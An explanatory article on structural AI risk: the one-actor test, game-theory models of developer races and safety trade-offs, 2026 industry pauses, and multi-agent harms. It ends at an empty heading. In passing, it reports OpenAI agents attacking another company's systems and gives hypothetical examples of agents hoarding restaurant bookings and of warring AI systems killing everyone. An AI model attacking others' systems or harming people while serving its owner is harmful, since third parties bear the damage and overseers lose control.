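# Structural risks from AI systems built and run by many companies, and how they differ from the risks of a single dangerous technology

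## What is a structural risk?

A structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a risk of harm that arises from the incentives and interactions of many people, companies or AI systems, and that would mostly remain if any one of them behaved differently. Climate change is the usual analogy. Nobody intends it, the engines and power stations that cause it work as designed, and scrapping any one of them would change almost nothing. With AI, the actors are developers (the companies that train AI models), deployers (the companies that put the models to use), governments that compete over the technology and, increasingly, AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats, with little human direction.

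The term "structural risk" goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article on Lawfare, an American site about law and national security. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to how most people then sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that someone used AI for an unethical purpose, such as forging a video of a politician or automating a phishing campaign. An accident meant that an AI system did something its makers never wanted, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, had already used "accident" in a technical sense, for "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from machine learning systems", for instance when designers give a system the wrong objective.

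### The last step in a causal chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both headings direct attention to the last step in the causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. People then think of remedies that apply at that step, such as writing ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing the guilty. The causal chain often runs back much further, and a government that looks only at the last step misses most of the places where it could act.

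Their other complaint is that people who worry about misuse or accidents focus on one agent whose better behaviour would cut the risk by a lot. That agent is either a malicious person, whose motives or access could be changed, or an engineer, who could be more patient, competent or careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing any one agent would leave the level of risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may help more to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask what set the snow off. They took the word "structural" from social science, which contrasts "structure" (the situation people act in) with "agency" (what they choose to do in it).

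By their argument, a risk is structural if no change to a single person, company or system would have prevented the harm. We call this the one-actor test.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies planned to mobilise by rail on interlocking schedules, so a government had to decide quickly and could not mobilise partially. On one prominent reading of 1914, this contributed to the outbreak and scope of a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. The test here is to imagine a more patient man in charge of one general staff. His neighbours' timetables would still have rewarded speed, his own trains would still have needed days of warning, and the main effect of his patience would have been that his army arrived late. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains worked as their builders intended, so the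 risk was structural if this reading is right. Historians and political scientists still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the result of the test is disputed too. A historian who believes that one government wanted the war, and would have found a way to start it with or without the timetables, would say that changing that government would have prevented it.

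The other example is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that more or better engineers might have helped, but that career pressure inside the company and market pressure from outside had both pushed the team towards taking the risk.

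The test gives different answers for this crash and for the risk of similar crashes. The victim would have lived if the team had left the brake on, so the crash itself was not a structural harm. The risk of similar crashes looks more structural, because a more cautious team would have faced the same rivals and the same chief executive and might have lost its funding, while engineers at other companies went on working in the same market. Even so, the case is mixed, because a different chief executive could have removed some of the pressure without anyone else changing.

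The one-actor test therefore works better on risks than on single events, and its answers come in degrees. It measures how much of the risk would be left after the best change that any one actor could make. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worded their claim in terms of the level of risk rather than single events, but some later writers did not.

The test also depends on who counts as an actor. A legislature is a single body, and one law could have kept the brakes on at every company. If that made the risk non-structural, hardly any risk within one country would qualify as structural, yet Zwetsloot and Dafoe name legislatures, agencies and courts as the usual domestic remedy. The test makes most sense if it covers only changes in the competitors' behavior, and not changes made by whoever sets the rules of the competition.

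### Two directions

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the ways AI can change the structure from the ways the structure can change how people build and use AI.

To assess AI's effect on structure, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the technology can push leaders into expensive or dangerous decisions even when they are well-meaning and competent. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. Better collection and processing of data might let one state track missiles and submarines that used to be safe from discovery. A government that fears for its arsenal then has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. Even if no AI system were involved in the resulting war, AI would have raised the risk of it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

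They make a similar point about cyber operations, where states already face a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive measures make the other side less safe and so provoke a response. States break into one another's networks as a precaution, and the pressure to do so grows if AI helps attackers more than defenders. Their economic examples also require no malfunction or malicious intent. Markets may tip towards monopoly if AI favours large companies, firms may replace workers because software has become cheaper, and privacy may shrink because personal data has become easier to gather and sell.

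The Uber crash illustrates the opposite direction, in which existing pressures shape what engineers build. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give another example by quoting Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence. Work knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, and he thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and American forces were at a disadvantage against opponents "operating at machine speed". A company under similar pressure can at least hope that a regulator will bind its competitors too, but states have no authority above them that could do this. When the competitors are AI developers, this pattern is usually called a race dynamic, in which each developer gives up some safety because waiting would let a rival get ahead.

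Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, gave the two directions plainer names. "AI risks with structural causes" arise when incentives push people to build or release AI unsafely. "Non-AI risks partly caused by AI" are harms whose immediate cause need not be an AI system, such as the nuclear war above. Structural risks can overlap with the older headings. In one of their examples, researchers gain reputation by publishing language models, and somebody then uses the models for mass misinformation. The incentive to publish is structural, but the harm still depends on someone choosing to deceive people. In another example, competent companies with no ill intent hand more and more control to AI systems because doing so is the only way to stay competitive.

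### Later definitions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), published by Google DeepMind in April 2025, comes close to a formal definition of structural risks. It describes them as harms from "multi-agent dynamics involving multiple people, organizations, or AI systems" that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system at or above the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it separates structural risks from three other areas of risk. In misuse, the user is the adversary. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system does harm without knowing it.

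This definition repeats the one-actor test almost word for word (Dafoe is a co-author), but its addition matters because most technical work on AI safety tries to improve the alignment or controls of one system at a time. Structural risks, so defined, are those that would remain even if that work succeeded on any one system. Shah and colleagues put them outside the scope of their paper because they often call for new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot supply, though they expect better alignment techniques to help whoever tries to create them.

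The same paper contains two other descriptions of the term that do not quite match the definition. In an overview diagram, a structural risk is one where "no single agent is at fault". In a later chapter, structural risks are harms that no human or AI intends, and whose cause develops slowly enough that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. If several firms' trading programs reacted to one another and crashed a market within minutes, and correcting any one program would not have stopped the crash, the harm would be structural under the counterfactual definition but not under the later description, because there was no time to act. It would not be a mistake in the paper's sense either, since no single system's outputs led directly to the harm. The diagram's description also differs from the definition, because a hundred negligent companies can all be at fault even when reforming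 one of them may change very little.

Of the three wordings, the counterfactual one suits AI agents best, because speed is part of what worries people about them. *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for agents, defines structural risk narrowly, as what may follow when agents replace human operators on a large scale. Agents act faster than people, leave people out, and tend to act alike because they had similar training. The study calls these risks "mostly theoretical" and not yet a reality. That judgement covers only agents, and Uber's engineers had responded to market pressure eight years earlier with no agents involved.

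Kyle Kilian of the Transformative Futures Institute works with a much wider notion. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, defines structural risks as the "dynamics" that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including chains of events that feed on one another, incentives and imbalances of power. He builds on Clarke's two groups and adds a third, so that his classes are these:

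- Antecedent structural causes, where something in society comes first. Economic or geopolitical rivalry leads a company to release a model before it has tested it properly, or a strong norm of open-source publication spreads powerful models to people who will misuse them.
- Antecedent AI system causes, where the technology comes first. Kilian's leading example is the recommendation algorithms of social media, which many people hold partly responsible for political polarisation.
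- Deleterious feedback loops, where each side drives the other. States distrust one another's autonomous weapons, so they automate more of their own, which deepens the distrust.

Kilian concedes that the sorting is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", since every interaction sets off others across the classes. A more serious problem is that his definition doesn't depend on whether stopping one actor would prevent the harm. He puts the use of an AI system to design a biological weapon under antecedent system causes, but it is plainly misuse under the older scheme, because stopping the person who does it would prevent the harm. He also holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. That may well be true, and it suits his purpose of mapping scenarios and simulating how causes interact. But a term that covers nearly everything does little to help decide whether a given danger calls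 for fixing a company or changing the conditions under which all companies work.

Other writers treat structure as something that makes separate dangers worse. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's notion of a risk factor, a condition that may destroy nothing by itself but raises the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential) or weakens the response to one. A war between great powers is the standard example. They connect structural risk with two pictures of AI from Dafoe, as an ecology of many interacting systems and as a general-purpose technology that people use across most of the economy, like electricity. Someone who pictures AI as a single superintelligent machine has less reason to think about structure.

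The category closest to structural risk in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, is "multi-agent risks". It covers conflict and collusion between AI systems, failures that cascade from one system to the next, and new security holes that appear when systems interact. One anonymous respondent called these "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own", and added that proper controls on deployed systems can reduce dangers such as coordinated cyberattacks. If controls on each system were enough regardless of what the others did, those attacks would not be structural in the sense used here. Whether a risk is structural depends on how much difference one participant can make alone, not simply on how many take part.

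The word "structural" also appears in discussions of single organisations. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), AI companies may be "structurally predisposed to drift toward failure" even while they complete every safety procedure. This claim is about a company's internal workings, and reorganising the company could stop the drift, whatever its rivals do. The drift is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense only if something outside the company, such as competition, would soon bring it back.

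### Structural and systemic

"Systemic risk" is sometimes used as a synonym for structural risk, but the two differ. In finance, systemic risk is the danger that trouble at one bank spreads to others until credit stops flowing to the whole economy. It can spread because banks owe each other money, or because they hold the same assets and all try to sell at once. Some structural risks from AI work this way, but others, such as a society's slow loss of privacy, involve no contagion or collapse. A systemic risk may also not be structural, since a financial crisis can begin at one very large bank whose directors would have prevented it had they been more prudent.

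The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, in one respect nearly the opposite. The Act ties the term to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Such a risk must significantly affect the Union's market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". According to a recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The term therefore applies to one model at a time. A model with no rivals could carry systemic risk, but a thousand smaller models that did harm only in combination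 would each stay below the threshold.

Researchers on interacting AI systems use the phrase in another way. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists risks such as a gradual decline in the quality of what a group of systems produces, emerging distrust among the systems, and echo chambers in which the group splits into opposing factions. Most of these would count as structural risks too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic games, notes that agents can each be well-intentioned and competent and still produce disaster together. People have spent centuries building treaties, contracts and regulators to prevent such outcomes, and AI systems now enter similar situations mostly without these protections.

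### A category, or a way of looking?

Clarke and Whittlestone treat structural risk primarily as a perspective, which means asking how incentives contribute to a danger. This question applies to any danger, including those usually called accidents or misuse. On their view, it therefore makes no sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is structural, or how much effort structural risk deserves compared with other kinds. One can still ask how much structural causes matter for a particular risk, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it. They allow that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but its boundaries would be vague.

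The following January, the AI safety researcher David Krueger made the kind of statement they had warned about. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he wrote that he thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, "like climate change". (Kilian cites both Krueger and Clarke for the view that most AI risks are inherently structural, which fits Krueger but hardly fits Clarke.) Krueger mainly objected to the terms "accident" and "misuse". He argued that calling a catastrophe an accident absolves the people who built and released the technology, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that they meant to do harm. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.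 Economists call the risk imposed on others an externality, and Krueger expects developers to neglect it unless regulators step in.

Several readers thought that Krueger had misunderstood what the word "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied under Krueger's post that in talk about products the word tends to assign blame. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that excuses everyone, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he still thought "structural" was often the better description. He worried that talk of accidents leads people to conclude that developers just need to be more careful, when developers have standing incentives to be less careful.

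Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, had a more practical objection: newcomers who hear about extinction from AI tend to assume that someone must have wanted it, so he needs a word for the case in which nobody did. He pointed out that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island "accident" still assigned plenty of blame. Yet Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse do not cover every case. In his example, two countries at war each use a powerful AI system to win, and the fighting between the systems kills everyone. Each system did roughly what its generals wanted, and neither country need have been a bad actor. Krueger added a note saying that he objected mainly to treating the two words as a dichotomy, and much less to the words themselves. By the end, the two men disagreed largely about the words' connotations.

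Shah's worry about blame still needs an answer, since a company could easily use the word "structural" as an excuse. A company can be to blame for its part in a structural risk, because the one-actor test concerns what would have happened, while blame depends on what people knew and chose. A developer that releases a model it believes to be unsafe, because its rivals are doing the same, is both reckless and caught in a structural risk. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post lists the grades that lawyers use (intent, known side effects, recklessness, negligence, accident), and any of the middle grades can apply to twenty companies at once. Krueger made the same kind of point there about the Uber engineers, saying he found it hard to believe that they did not realise they were making the car less safe.

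By the time he answered that comment, Clarke had come to think that the talk of structure "mostly just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". He argued that when something goes wrong, the cause can be malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and that people thinking about AI should take all of them into account. He added that risks could be sorted by whichever cause is mostly responsible, but that it is unclear what "mostly" means.

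That complaint about the label is fair, and it applies to much of the looser writing on the subject. The one-actor test answers part of it. Whether, and by how much, a risk would shrink if one company changed course is a factual question, and the answer determines whether pressure on that company is worth much. So someone could in principle check Krueger's "large majority" claim risk by risk. So far it is his judgement, and he offers no estimate to support it.

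A discrete technology risk, by contrast, comes from an identifiable device, material or capability that an authority can locate, count and restrict. A stockpile of nerve agent is a clear example, and people who compare AI to the nuclear bomb usually have this kind of risk in mind.

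## Why do developers who want to be careful still take risks?

AI developers worry about racing one another. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A developer can sincerely share this concern and still cut its testing short, because it gains from moving faster while much of the harm falls on others.

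*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that a company that is first may be able to patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for users to switch, and buy up scarce chips, data and researchers before anyone else does. Holding back alone does little good, because the careful company falls behind and everyone still lives with the products of the companies that didn't hold back.

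Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that a company certain to finish first would spend as much on safety as customers, courts and regulators rewarded. If a rival might overtake it, the company benefits more from spending that money on speed. Cutting safety spending to move faster also pushes the other companies down the ranking, which gives them a reason to cut theirs.

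### Two companies

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If one rushes while the other is careful, the one that rushes gets 80 and leaves 20. Each company that rushes also creates some chance of a disaster, which costs both companies 10 on average. (The numbers are invented.)

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
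| **A rushes** | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

Whatever B does, A earns 20 more by rushing, because it takes 30 of the market from B and accepts 10 in expected damage to itself. B loses 40 in total, which A has no financial reason to care about. B faces the same choice, so both rush, and each ends up with 30 instead of 50. The table leaves out the public, which would also suffer in a disaster.

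The result depends on the size of the damage. If both companies lost more than 30 on average each time one of them rushed, each would do better by being careful, whatever the other did. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about whether the damage is that large, or whether the companies think it is.

Askell and colleagues use a table of this kind, with letters in place of numbers, to pick out five things that make cooperation more likely:

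- High trust: each company thinks the other will probably be careful.
- Shared upside: both do well if both are careful (the 50s in the table).
- Low exposure: a company that is careful alone loses little (the 10).
- Low advantage: a company that rushes alone gains little (the 70).
- Shared downside: both do badly if both rush (the 30s).

In the table above, trust alone doesn't make a company careful, because even if it is certain that its rival will be careful, it gets 70 by rushing and only 50 by being careful. But suppose that customers leave a company that rushes if its rival is careful, which reduces the payoff from rushing alone by 25, to 45. If both rush, each still gets 30, because the customers have nowhere else to go. A now does better to be careful if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above 80 per cent, so its choice depends on how much it trusts B.

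Real companies also make this choice repeatedly, and can respond to a rival's behaviour in the next round. Askell and her co-authors therefore think a table showing a single round is likely to make people too pessimistic. On the other hand, a table assumes that each company can tell what the other did, and outsiders often can't see how much testing a developer has skipped.

### Ten developers

With more developers, one company's restraint removes a smaller share of the risk. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If one developer gives up its whole business, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 per cent, so about nine-tenths of the risk remains. If all ten instead halved their individual risks, the chance would fall to about 4.9 per cent.

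This example applies the one-actor test with numbers, but it assumes that the developers are equally dangerous and that their failures are independent. If one developer carried a 5 per cent risk and the other nine 0.5 per cent each, the total risk would be about 9.2 per cent, and stopping the worst one would cut it to 4.4 per cent. A regulator should then target that one company. The failures would not be independent if the developers shared a flaw.

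Its least realistic assumption is probably that nobody reacts when one company stops. If that company's customers and engineers moved to the other nine, and each of those became slightly more dangerous (1.1 per cent instead of 1), the total would climb back to about 9.5 per cent. The total would instead fall further if the remaining companies took the chance to slow down.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such reactions among three developers. The period it covers begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Developers that race spend half of their computing power this way, reach the end of the period in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe along the way. Gan takes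 the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario, not an estimate.

If one of the three cuts its capability research to almost nothing, the other two also cut theirs, from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A rule that held all three to the same near-zero level would bring the risk down to 6 per cent, so one developer's cut achieves 27 per cent of the reduction that the rule would. By Gan's formula, the risk would have been about 61 per cent if the rivals had not reacted, so their cuts lower it by only about 4 percentage points.

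Gan also separates two reasons for racing that the two-company table combines. A developer may go too fast because it bears only a share of the harm, or because arriving early improves its odds of winning the market. In the 75 per cent scenario, the contest for the market explains most of the extra risk. When Gan lowers the danger to 25 per cent, the shared harm explains slightly more than half of it on average. These results can't show that real developers race, since Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the modelled developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the contest is half as strong, they spend 8 per cent, and the risk is 49 per cent.

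### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model that shows in more detail how the danger depends on the number of competitors, their hostility and their knowledge of one another. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so any increase in safety sets a team back in the race by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

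A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, μ, determines how much differences in ability matter. When μ is large, the most able team usually wins, so teams gain little by cutting corners on safety.

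Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capabilities, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. Against that, it adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

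s = μ / (e × n),

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. (If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) More teams mean less safety, because a team with many rivals seldom wins and so gives up little by making its rare victories more dangerous.

If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks with safety because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can keep without tempting the runner-up to overtake. This limit rises with the gap, from almost no safety when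 the rival is close behind to complete safety when the lead is large.

With μ set at 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In Armstrong and his co-authors' model of an AI race, adding teams raises the risk, and reducing the hostility between them lowers it. The risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, which surprised the researchers. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams neglect safety and the winner among many teams is seldom weak. And when capability and hostility both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's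 capability than only their own.

The model depends heavily on a single finishing line, where the winner takes the prize and nothing matters afterwards. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may have no such line and that companies may compete to stay ahead year after year. They also concede that being first may not be worth much, because a company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. If those advantages are large, companies have much less reason to race.

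### Safer technology, riskier race

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that better safety research can make things worse. They model two states rather than two companies. Each state learns more about a dangerous technology over time, and at every step it can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the most powerful version raises the state's chance of winning but also the chance of a disaster that hurts both states.

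In one of their examples, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low. If the powerful version carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, the two states can end up deploying nothing until the state that is behind catches up, and then using only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. Engineers who cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each deployment safer but a disaster more likely overall, because the two states would no longer wait or choose the weaker version.

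Beyond a certain point, further safety improvements do reduce the total risk. That point comes sooner when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would take the risk anyway. The finding therefore applies to a middle range, where research makes a technology safe enough to tempt people but still too dangerous to use. It isn't an argument against safety research in general.

Gan finds a milder version of the same effect. If all three developers must use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, they raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent and use less to serve customers. The risk still falls, from 75 to about 54 per cent, but by less than it would have if they had kept capability research at 50 per cent.

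Stafford and his co-authors also argue that a race can be more dangerous when one developer is behind than when the race is close. In their model, a capable laggard that badly wants to win may cut corners to catch up, then behave more carefully once it has drawn level. A laggard too far behind to hope to win takes fewer risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a behavioural study that varied the private risk across three groups, reports in its title a similar effect in people. A game played by volunteers is weak evidence about how a company's board would act, but it provides some evidence of how people behave, which the models can't.

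### When slowing down pays

The models so far make restraint look hopeless unless somebody enforces it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a less pessimistic answer by letting two firms watch each other and, at any moment, race, pause or choose any speed in between. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at its own steady rate. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The further the leader gets past the threshold, the higher that chance can go.

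The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of safety:

- When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level at the threshold cannot keep to its pace for good. Either would gain by breaking away.
- In a middle range, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria. Each firm does what it expects the other to do, even though (except at the very bottom of the range) both would prefer the slower path.
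- When the danger is high, keeping pace is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. A leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never slows down, because the danger it avoids is worth more than the lead it loses.

In the middle range, a single firm can have little at stake. In one worked example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival won't slow down too, earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough to make the leader race if it expects the rival to keep racing. If it expects the rival to slow down once the two are level, slowing down first leads to a permanently safe path.

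Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. A firm can gain a larger lead by cheating if it can build up capability in private before its rival sees the deployed product. In the middle range, provided the danger has a low enough ceiling, restraint survives only if the delay before the rival sees the product is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite result, that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, because their teams choose a level of safety only once. A team that learns of a close rival can therefore only cut corners, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the news to catch a cheat and respond. Companies that release several models a year look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, though a final race towards one decisive system would look more like the situation Armstrong and colleagues describe.

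The model has limitations. It includes only two firms, and it assumes that safety improves at the same rate whatever they do, even if they spend more on it. It also assumes that firms care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms gave weight to the rest of society's losses.

### Customers, courts and reputation

Competition doesn't always work against safety. Drug companies are in a hurry too, but they don't generally race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Customers who can recognise an unsafe product refuse to buy it or pay less for it, injured people sue, and a company with a bad record finds it harder to sell its next product. If all this worked perfectly, even a company that cared only about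 profit would spend the right amount on safety.

They doubt that it works as well for AI. Customers can't inspect a large AI model for safety, just as passengers can't inspect an aeroplane's software, and the developers themselves understand their models poorly. Many of the people harmed aren't customers. If a court buys a biased tool for deciding which defendants wait for trial in jail, the defendants suffer rather than the court. Some harms, such as a loss of trust in anything people read online, are so spread out that nobody could attribute them to one company. And a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from risking an enormous disaster.

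*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that competition can affect safety spending differently for deployers and developers. In the paper's model, one developer sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, so making the chatbot safer lowers its costs and lets it take business from the others. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency and the fees it negotiates return only part of that benefit.

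The argument that competition can reward safety has merit, but it applies narrowly. Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors of the kind that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risks. Competition seems to reward safety where failures are frequent, visible and traceable to the firm that caused them. The race models are about rare disasters that ruin everyone at once, which meet none of these conditions.

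### The test of 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on the safeguards that its models need, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

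That is close to the formula from Armstrong and his co-authors, in which a leader that can see how far behind its rivals are keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. A company would also act this way if it cared about safety but believed that its own restraint would achieve little, as in the ten-developer example. One company's change of policy can't confirm a model, but the condition it chose is the one that matters in race models.

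The second development was a series of pauses that no law or agreement required. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some training of its latest models after its agents had attacked another company's systems. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said it had also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving software tools for its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models...* (2026).

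Some of their rivals did not stop. Elon Musk's AI company released a new model on 12 August (*SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 9to5Mac, 2026). Google announced its next flagship on 30 September, though with restricted access at first (*Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 9to5Google, 2026). Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, 2026).

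In the simplest race models, a company shouldn't pause while its rivals carry on, so the August pauses need explaining. One explanation is that they caused little delay. They lasted weeks and covered only part of the companies' work, and OpenAI began to release its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after the largest run restarted. A company with any lead at all can absorb a delay like that. Another explanation is that the companies no longer share the harm. If OpenAI's agents break into somebody's network again, OpenAI alone will face the lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. In the two-company table, that raises the cost of rushing above 30 for the company that rushes, which makes being careful the selfish choice. A third is that the companies now think the danger is high enough to be in the range where Fudenberg and Koh find that a leader gains from a short pause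 even if its rival never slows down. The companies' staff may also have wanted to avoid causing a disaster, a motive that the profit-only models leave out.

The August pauses are too short to show which explanation is right. OpenAI's September pause is a better test because it had no fixed length. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The pause may also be expensive, because OpenAI has shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was unclear in early October whether the pause had ended. If OpenAI holds out for months while competitors sell better models, that will be important evidence against the simple race models. The case for those models will be much stronger if OpenAI resumes training soon after a rival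 pulls ahead, with few new safeguards.

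## What happens when AI agents with different owners interact?

A developer that can pause its own training runs still can't control what its agents encounter once customers deploy them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so its owner can choose one later and cancel the rest.

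Suppose the town has 50 restaurants with 20 tables each, and 200 households want to eat out. The first 20 assistants each book a table at every restaurant, which fills all 1,000 tables and leaves the other 180 households with nothing. If one of those 20 assistants had booked only one table, the next assistant would have taken the other 49, and 179 households would still have gone without. Every assistant did what its owner wanted, and correcting any one of them would have gotten a table for only one more household, so the harm is structural by the one-actor test.

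The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) warns that interactions between agents could do more serious harm in government services, critical infrastructure and military operations. Hammond and colleagues point out that aligning each agent with its owner wouldn't prevent all of this harm, because an agent that serves its owner faithfully also takes its owner's side in a dispute.

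### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

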